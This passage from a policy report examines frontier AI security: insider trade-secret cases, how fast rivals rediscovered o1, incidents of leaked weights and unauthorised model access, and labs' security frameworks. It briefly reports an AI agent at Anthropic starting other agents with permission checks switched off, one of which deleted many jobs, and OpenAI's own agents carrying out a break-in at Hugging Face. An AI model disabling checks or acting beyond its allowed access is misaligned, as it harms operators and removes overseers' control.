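On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage half of that verdict but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. But prosecutors still had to prove that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that. He saw only an intention to "make money off the Chinese government", according to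 the ruling as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each theft count had carried up to ten years. Ding is appealing. In October, the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

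The case is good evidence of how easily an employee can copy files, but it reveals little about how much the files help a rival. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If someone that disorganised could take thousands of pages from one of the world's best-defended technology companies, a trained agent with the same access could probably take more.

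### xAI, Apple and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI sued both an engineer, Xuechen Li, and OpenAI, the rival that had tried to hire him. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August 2025, accused Li of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of shares, resigned three days later, and then admitted in writing that he had taken secrets. Li denies wrongdoing.

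A court quickly barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that, as a result, xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used anything Li took, because he never started work there.

xAI sued OpenAI anyway in September 2025. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time, two of whom had allegedly copied source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported.

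xAI's amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and wanted to know how xAI had trained its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the suit for good on 15 June. She held that asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring, and that treating it as encouragement to steal could make employers liable whenever they did it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains.

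This makes job interviews a lawful way to learn about competitors. Candidates still must not reveal confidential details, but a skilled interviewer can learn a lot from general answers about what worked, what failed and what took longest.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but it raises the same questions. Apple alleges that OpenAI used job interviews to draw out confidential knowledge (Forlini, 2026, *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*). It also alleges that OpenAI coached departing employees to hide where they were going so that they would keep access to Apple's files during the usual two weeks' notice (Claims Journal, 2026, *Apple Suing OpenAI, Two Former Employees for Trade Secrets Theft*).

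OpenAI denies the allegations and, in *Apple is getting this wrong*, blames Apple for often failing to remove access when people leave. In October, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). On 27 November, it countersued, accusing a man who worked at OpenAI for six months of taking documents about its devices and then returning to Apple. Apple denies using him to get confidential information.

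The legal boundary is in roughly the same place in these cases. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), said that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, but that using confidential documents they brought would be a problem. Some other states let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California rejects that argument, and possessing a secret there is not misappropriation by itself, unless someone improperly acquires, discloses or uses it.

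### How quickly others rediscovered o1

A company that can prove theft may not be able to prove that a rival used the stolen material. The lawyer Sarah Tishler, writing for Beck Reed Riden, compares AI with a 2019 case about self-driving cars. WeRide's former chief executive had allegedly copied its code and founded a competitor. The competitor showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another executive left WeRide. An expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court accepted this as evidence of misappropriation.

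That inference is much weaker for AI models, because rivals can catch up in ten weeks. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method, but it said it had used reinforcement learning and published graphs showing that accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent reasoning.

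| Reasoning model | Released | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 19 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

The early previews were weaker than the later models, but DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released six and a half weeks earlier. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, publicly congratulated DeepSeek and said it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, and he had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. In February 2024, before o1 came out, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. Distillation may explain part of DeepSeek's speed,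 although OpenAI made distillation harder by hiding o1's reasoning.

Staff moving between companies does not explain the order in the table. Anthropic is in the same city as OpenAI and had hired many of its people, yet it released a reasoning model after DeepSeek and Alibaba did. Release dates are an imperfect guide, because a company may finish a model long before releasing it.

The idea behind o1 stayed secret for longer before the model's release than after it. News reports in November 2023 already described an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school mathematics problems, and later reports identified it as the forerunner of o1. OpenAI had therefore been ahead for at least ten months before the launch, and its rivals followed two to five months after it. They learned from the launch that the approach was worth a large investment. A leading company could keep that knowledge secret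 for longer by not releasing the model, but it would lose the revenue and its staff could still leave.

One quick rediscovery does not prove that every secret is short-lived. Many researchers were already trying to make models reason, so o1 was probably easier to copy than an idea nobody else had considered. Known examples are also biased towards secrets that came out, because outsiders cannot measure how long a secret lasts until it does.

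### How much secrets are worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few years in algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more compute. The historical trend makes this estimate reasonable for a lead that long. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, methods become ten times more efficient in about 27 months and 100 times more efficient in about 53.

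But the actual lead is much shorter. At the same rate, six months of progress is worth only 1.7 times as much compute (2^(6/8)), and 18 months is worth 4.8 times. Even these figures assume the follower knows none of the improvements from that period. But if AI-driven research cut the halving time to three months, six months of secrets would be worth four times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues give another reason for caution in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models, one at a time, to measure how much each had contributed. These measured contributions, combined with published estimates for other innovations, accounted for a gain of less than 100 times.

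Most of the missing gain came from improvements that work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Including this effect let them explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

A simplified formula shows why this matters for theft:

efficiency gain = (C / C₀)^k

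Here C is the developer's training compute, C₀ is the amount at which the old and new methods are equally good, and k sets how fast the advantage grows. Suppose k is 0.2, an invented value. A leader with 1,000 times C₀ gets a gain of about 4. A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute gets about 2.5, so the stolen method helps the thief, but less than it helped the leader.

This weakens the claim that secrets can substitute for chips, but secrets still have some value to a country with few chips. If a method shows its full value only in large training runs, discovering it requires large experiments. A thief with enough chips for one large run, but not for the twenty failed ones before it, would gain a lot by learning which method worked.

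Followers could get the largest of these gains without theft, because Google had published the transformer. For a follower only a few months behind, the secrets are probably worth roughly two to five times as much compute, though the higher figure assumes faster progress than the historical trend. That would help China a great deal, but it would not make up for a tenfold American advantage in chips.

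### Researchers who move between the United States and China

The United States employs many of the Chinese researchers who might otherwise help China catch up. The think tank MacroPolo studied papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024). Of the top fifth of researchers, 47 percent earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

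Most leading Chinese researchers at American institutions seem to stay there. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 of them from 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Those who leave can matter a lot, because one senior person may know how a whole programme works. In early 2025, for example, Wu Yonghui, a Google vice-president, joined the Chinese company ByteDance to lead its AI research.

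China also has strong researchers who have never worked abroad. Zegart and Johnston (2025), at the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation. This fits Chen's view that DeepSeek found important ideas independently. It also limits what the United States could achieve by watching people who return to China, though a few well-placed returnees could still teach the others what they learned abroad.

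### Personnel controls and their costs

The least controversial controls govern how people handle files. A company can restrict bulk copying, flag uploads to personal accounts, and remove access as soon as someone accepts a job elsewhere. These measures might have stopped Ding much earlier and would prevent disputes over leftover access like those in the Apple case, but they do not affect what people remember.

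Compartments limit how much each person knows. In the example above, cutting the number of people who know a method from 50 to ten reduces the chance that at least one of them leaves within six months from 94 to 43 percent. Compartments also slow research, because people cannot use or criticise ideas they have never heard. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer let scientists at Los Alamos discuss problems across groups because it helped solve them. Those scientists included Fuchs and Hall, who both passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

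Paid leave makes know-how older before it reaches a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind required some staff in Britain to wait up to a year before joining a competitor, while still paying them. If a rival is six months behind, a researcher who waits a year will know little that the rival has not already worked out, so this would work well against close competitors. It would also be affordable, since keeping 100 people on leave at $1 million each (invented figures) would cost $100 million a year. However, California makes it hard to force anyone to wait, and a contract is unlikely to stop a person who moves to China with its government's support. Some researchers would also refuse to join a company that might keep them idle for a year while the field moved on.

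Vetting aims to keep spies out or find them early. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that staff working on the most dangerous models should have federal vetting and clearances, continuous security training and programmes to detect insiders. He would leave most AI development alone. These measures would make it harder for a foreign service to recruit staff, but not impossible. British security officials cleared Fuchs for atomic work despite information about his communist past.

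The United States could also lose much of its talent under a full clearance system. American clearances are normally available only to citizens, so the usual rule would exclude many of the foreign-born researchers who help maintain the lead. Companies could sponsor exceptions or keep non-citizens on less sensitive work, but this would split research teams and prevent some of the best people from seeing the most important results.

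Screening people by nationality is both unfair and inaccurate. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff, including 300 born in China, and three of the 1,000 are leaking secrets, two of them born in China. Removing everyone born in China would exclude 298 innocent people and still leave one leaker. These numbers are invented, but leakers are rare enough that, under any plausible figures, far more innocent people than guilty ones would be excluded. A rule against foreigners would also not have excluded Hall, who was born in New York.

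Suspicion of Chinese researchers has already affected the courts and the labour market. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Law360 also reports that in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department brought many cases against academics and later dropped several. In a 2023 survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, roughly six in ten said they had thought about leaving the United States.

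In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected he was a communist. It kept him under restrictions for five years and then let him go to China, where he led development of the country's first ballistic missiles. AI companies can lose people in a similar way. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation accounted for about 40 percent of his decision. He stayed with an American-owned company, but others may not.

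## The record of thefts, leaks and break-ins at AI companies

Linwei Ding took chip designs and data-centre software from Google, but not a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed theft from a leading company seems to have come to light in the year since. But smaller companies have lost control of model weights. At larger companies, outsiders have obtained staff discussions, source code and contractors' files, and have gained use of a restricted model.

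### Weights that got out

The clearest theft happened at NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools. It launched an image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later someone broke into its code repositories, and by the next day the model was circulating on file-sharing networks. NovelAI confirmed the break-in, but its statement mentioned software and source code, not weights. Users who ran the files at home got the same pictures as paying customers with the same settings, so the thief had almost certainly taken the weights. The finding by Bengio and colleagues is therefore right about frontier models, but it holds for smaller companies only if "confirmed" means that the victim admitted losing the weights.

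NovelAI had made its model by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download. The thief gained the company's tuning, but the result of the expensive first stage of training was already public. People could use the stolen files within days because free software for running Stable Diffusion already existed.

Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model known as Miqu leaked through people who had permission to hold copies. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. A recipient, or someone posing as one, could pass on the files without breaking into Meta.

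In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. People noticed that its answers were much like those of a commercial model from Mistral, a French company. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

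A developer can avoid such leaks by not sharing copies of its weights, and the leading closed developers mostly don't share theirs. But they run their models in cloud companies' data centres, so the safety of the weights also depends on those companies' security.

All three cases became public because somebody published the files. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so these cases are poor evidence of how often states succeed.

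Around the start of November 2026, an anonymous user, burner22, uploaded *numbat*, which the user said was a stolen copy of an unfinished Anthropic model. The description lists its size as about 7.7 terabytes in 772 pieces, but the file list includes only the first piece. As evidence, the uploader points out that "numbat" appears as a codename in leaked Anthropic software and that the files are consistent with one another. However, anyone could have read the codename after the software leaked in March, and a forger could fill correctly formatted files with meaningless numbers. The test that worked for NovelAI would be much harder to fake, but it needs a complete model that produces sensible answers, and without one the claim is unsupported.

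### Access to a restricted model

The 2026 incident closest to a frontier weight theft involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. In April, a small group of outsiders used it. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's other models. One member also had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's systems.

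The outsiders could send the model prompts, but there is no sign that they could copy it. Anthropic could still monitor their use and cut them off. *Anthropic's most dangerous AI model just fell into the wrong hands* reports that they got in through a vendor's environment, and that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident had affected its own systems.

The information about Anthropic's other models came from a breach at Mercor, the data supplier that its competitor Scale AI sued in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a different group of hackers had already compromised. The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including job candidates' personal information. Mercor also handles data for AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

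If the four-terabyte figure is right, thieves took about as much data from Mercor, an important AI supplier, as RAND expected a weights file to contain. Mercor probably guarded its outgoing connections less tightly than a developer would guard its weights, so the theft is stronger evidence of the risk at suppliers than of how easily frontier weights could be stolen.

AI companies have also given outsiders early access to models by mistake. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, briefly offered some customers GPT-5.5 and other unreleased models. Some developers tried GPT-5.5 before the option disappeared. As in the Mythos Preview case, they used the model but did not obtain its weights.

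### Conversations and code

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the company did not believe the breach had exposed training data, algorithms, results or customer data. Staff discussions can still reveal which approaches worked.

OpenAI thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then on its staff, objected that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. His argument is sound for the forum, since a capable state can usually do what one individual can, but it does not show that the state could also have reached the weights, which OpenAI kept elsewhere.

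On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept speech. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras had recorded him about half a dozen times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

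No public evidence connects the recorder to a foreign government. In November Alfozan's lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia, his home country, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that he was wrong to assume they had finished investigating.

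The best-documented state intrusion was at Microsoft, where hackers broke into corporate email in late November 2023. The company and the US government linked them to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers guessed the password of an old test account and used it to reach the mailboxes of senior leaders and security and legal staff. Microsoft discovered them on 12 January 2024. A week later it said it had no evidence that they had reached source code or AI systems, but in March it reported that they had used information from the emails to get into some of its source code repositories.

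That correction is a reason to be cautious about early assurances, and about the statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, because "no evidence" often means that investigators have not found anything yet. The Russian hackers seem to have been interested mainly in what Microsoft knew about them, but they spent weeks inside one of the world's largest security companies, which also runs OpenAI's models for its customers.

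Other code has leaked without a state's involvement. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that days earlier the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Value the Markets puts the Claude Code leak at more than 500,000 lines. Competitors could learn how Anthropic connects a model to tools and what features it was planning, but the code did not contain the model or its training methods.

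Stolen code can also stay in circulation for months. In September 2026 someone offered Mistral's code for sale, and the company denied that anyone had broken in again. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the code looked much like material leaked in May. OpenAI investigated its systems after attackers compromised TanStack, an open-source library, and found no evidence that they had accessed user data, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*.

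### How quickly companies and the public found out

| Incident | Time until the company knew | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI theft, 2022 | About a day | About a day |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | A few months at most | About 15 months after OpenAI told its staff |
| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | About seven weeks | About eight weeks |
| Claude Code exposure, 2026 | Hours | Hours |
| Mythos Preview access, 2026 | Not known | About three weeks at most |
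| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | A few days | About two weeks after discovery |

The incidents discovered most quickly involved material that strangers could see on the internet. The Microsoft hackers, who wanted to stay hidden, remained inside its systems for weeks. More careful spies probably last longer, since Microsoft eventually noticed this intrusion.

Companies do not always disclose the breaches they discover. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI, according to Fortune (2024). The public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and did not appear to work for a government. By that standard, a company could choose not to disclose the theft of valuable research methods by an unidentified hacker.

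According to James (2026), OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's own AI agents were behind the July 2026 break-in. A foreign intelligence service would try much harder than those agents did to avoid leaving traces.

Governments may further delay disclosure. An agency that learns of a theft from its own spies may keep it secret to protect them, or ask the company to keep it secret while the agency watches the thief. Several people in Washington could therefore know about a theft from the second half of 2026 that is still missing from the public record.

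### What the silence is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a capable state has already stolen a frontier model, and suppose the victim would detect and disclose such a theft only one time in five. Out of 100 such cases, 50 involve a theft, and 40 of those thefts are not disclosed. The 50 cases without a theft also produce no disclosure. A theft has therefore occurred in 40 of the 90 cases with no disclosure, so if no theft has been disclosed, the analyst should lower the estimate from 50 to 44 percent.

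In general, if p is the estimate before considering the silence and q is the chance that a theft would become public, then:

revised estimate = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

| Estimate before considering the silence | Revised, if 1 in 5 thefts become public | If 1 in 2 do | If 9 in 10 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 29% |

The lack of public reports of weight theft is strong evidence against it only if nearly every theft becomes public. It is reasonable to assume that one in five does. Participants in Dean's second poll put the chance that the US government would learn of a weight theft within a month at 47 percent. If the public then heard about two in five of the thefts the government knew about, about 19 percent of all thefts would become public.

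The absence of public reports is stronger evidence against repeated theft than against a single theft. If a state had stolen five models and each theft had an independent one-in-five chance of becoming public, all five would stay secret only about a third of the time. Someone who had put the probability of those five thefts at 50 percent would lower it to about 25 percent after seeing no reports. However, the chances of exposure might not be independent, because one well-placed spy could take all five models and remain hidden.

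Some security professionals treat a theft as almost certain. Lindner told Fortune (2026) that if a random online group could get into Mythos Preview, China had already breached it. This is plausible if "breached" means that Chinese agents have used the model, since they could have exploited the same contractor. But the group never reached the weights, so its access is weak evidence that China has them.

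States may instead have preferred easier routes, such as distillation and hiring, or may be waiting for a better model to steal, as the Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*. The first explanation is weaker for hacking ability, because Chinese models remained much further behind in hacking than in other areas.

Another possibility is that states have tried and failed. Companies rarely publish failed attempts, so outsiders could not tell a successful defence from a lack of interest or a hidden theft. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. That level is not meant to stop a determined state, so repeated failure by one seems unlikely.

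The performance of Chinese models offers a little evidence about whether weights have been stolen, even if no one discloses a theft. Anyone holding the weights of Mythos Preview could have removed its refusals and used it to teach another model to hack. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released three months after Mythos Preview, never achieved the most serious kind of attack in the British and American browser tests. Moonshot therefore probably did not have a stolen copy early enough to use it in training. An intelligence service could still have had one and kept it from Chinese companies, which would have reduced the chance of anyone discovering the theft.

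## How well AI companies are protected against states

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times first reported the reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes the newspaper's description of the reviews but does not claim it can stop a capable foreign government.

### The Financial Times report

The newspaper got the grades from two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal. Another account of its report, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), also puts both companies at the third level or a little under it, but the summary line of Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both below it. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

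Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3, a level she considers well below what is needed against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk, and that the government should require them to do more.

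Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reviewers without that access have to infer a lot from documents, interviews and past incidents, which is a good reason to doubt a precise grade. It casts much less doubt on the conclusion that a state could get in, because Anthropic can inspect its own systems and has concluded the same.

Other outsiders had already made similar estimates. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a two-part essay on the security of unreleased models, describes frontier companies' protection as broadly equivalent to SL3. A former member of Anthropic's security team argued in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that companies were not yet ready for state attackers, but thought the problem was solvable. These views may all rest on the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than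 agreement between three separate inspections would be.

Security has probably improved since 2024. That June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, had found "pitiful" protection against espionage at some leading laboratories. Gladstone relied on conversations with insiders and did not use RAND's scale, so nobody can calculate how much the companies have improved.

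### Whom Anthropic's security standard leaves out

Anthropic publishes the most detail about its security, so its documents are the best way to check the grades. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic first applied them in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. In its report on that decision, Anthropic described the security measures as protection against "non-state threat actors".

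Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard before putting it into effect. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, called for ASL-3 to harden security against non-state attackers and "provide some defense against state-level attackers". On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote that had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, so that it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. The standard still covered basic insider risk, which Anthropic defined as the risk from people who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process the weights.

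That change puts ASL-3 below RAND's SL3 in one respect. SL3 is meant to stop employees who misuse legitimate access, but ASL-3 does not commit Anthropic to stopping those with the most useful access. A reviewer could reasonably place Anthropic "just below" SL3 from the texts alone. In practice, however, Anthropic requires two people to approve access to the weights, which makes theft harder for one dishonest employee.

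Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop alone to meet a high standard, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

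The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two points:

- when a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons
- when AI can do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has helped to double the pace of AI progress

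For the first, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for threats. It does not promise to reach SL4 on its own in either case, but it will follow the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

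*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the reasoning behind the policy's rewrite, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. RAND made that judgement about SL5, but Anthropic recommends SL4, so the difficulty of SL5 doesn't explain why the company cannot commit to SL4. The burden of meeting SL4 when rivals don't might explain it.

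The timing is also a problem for a plan that depends on a lead, because a company that waited until AI had doubled the pace of progress before building SL4 protection would be exposed during the months when a stolen model is most useful for research. Anthropic accepts that adding earlier thresholds with weaker requirements may be sensible. The research projects it has already started might shorten the delay in building SL4 protection, but they do not themselves protect the weights.

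Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers and governments that join a credible safety regime would not have to protect their weights from one another. That would make an agreement easier to join, but it would also make cheating more attractive, because a cheating member's spies would face weaker defences.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. Faisal quotes Anthropic as calling sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop such attackers, though it is investing heavily to change that. This admission is more persuasive than an anonymous grade because it comes from people who know the defences and have a commercial reason to make them sound strong. But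 it is first-hand evidence only about Anthropic, which cannot inspect its competitors' systems.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its weights. These include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, a list of programs allowed to run, hardware security keys, separated networks, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. RAND recommends several of these, and together they would make a copied password much less useful than it was to the Russian hackers at Microsoft. But Anthropic blacked out caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which six, and those caveats could be anything from trivial details to exceptions large enough for a spy to use.

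Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to become harder. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. Theft also becomes more attractive as the company blocks distillation and checks its customers more carefully. A company could therefore improve its security every year and still become less well protected against states.

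The commentary also describes an incident inside Anthropic that did not involve spies. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, an obvious sign that someone quietly copying information would not have left. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

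Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Such voluntary disclosure is a reason not to rank companies by the number of weaknesses they admit, since a competitor that had worse security but disclosed less would look better.

### What the other companies promise

The other leading companies have published similar frameworks, but most are vaguer about security. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

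OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a "High" security standard for models that could greatly help someone cause severe harm. The standard lists controls such as layered defences and restricted access, but it is not tied to a RAND level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels and recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it.

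Meta's Frontier AI Framework calls for limited access and protection against hacking for its most dangerous models, but does not specify how skilled a hacker the protection should stop. xAI's Risk Management Framework aims to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor", so it does not claim to stop governments.

| Company and date of text | Security target | Attackers covered | Outside check on weight security |
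|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | ASL-3; recommends SL4 for the whole industry at higher capabilities | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and basic insiders | Outside reviewers for risk reports on highly capable models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its own "High" standard | No fixed class | Third-party audits are among the listed controls |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | Those in the matching RAND level | None specified |
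| Meta, February 2025 | Protection against hacking and copying of weights | No fixed class | None specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Prevent theft by motivated non-state attackers | Non-state attackers | None required |

In these texts, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind name a level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and both reserve it for models above a high threshold. Google DeepMind also presents its levels as recommendations for the whole industry. Readers therefore cannot use the table to rank how well the companies are actually protected. Google has defended itself against state hackers for many years and may be better protected than a company with more ambitious written goals.

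*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria were grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 52 percent. SaferAI found that the companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would accept or state the level of capability at which they would pause development.

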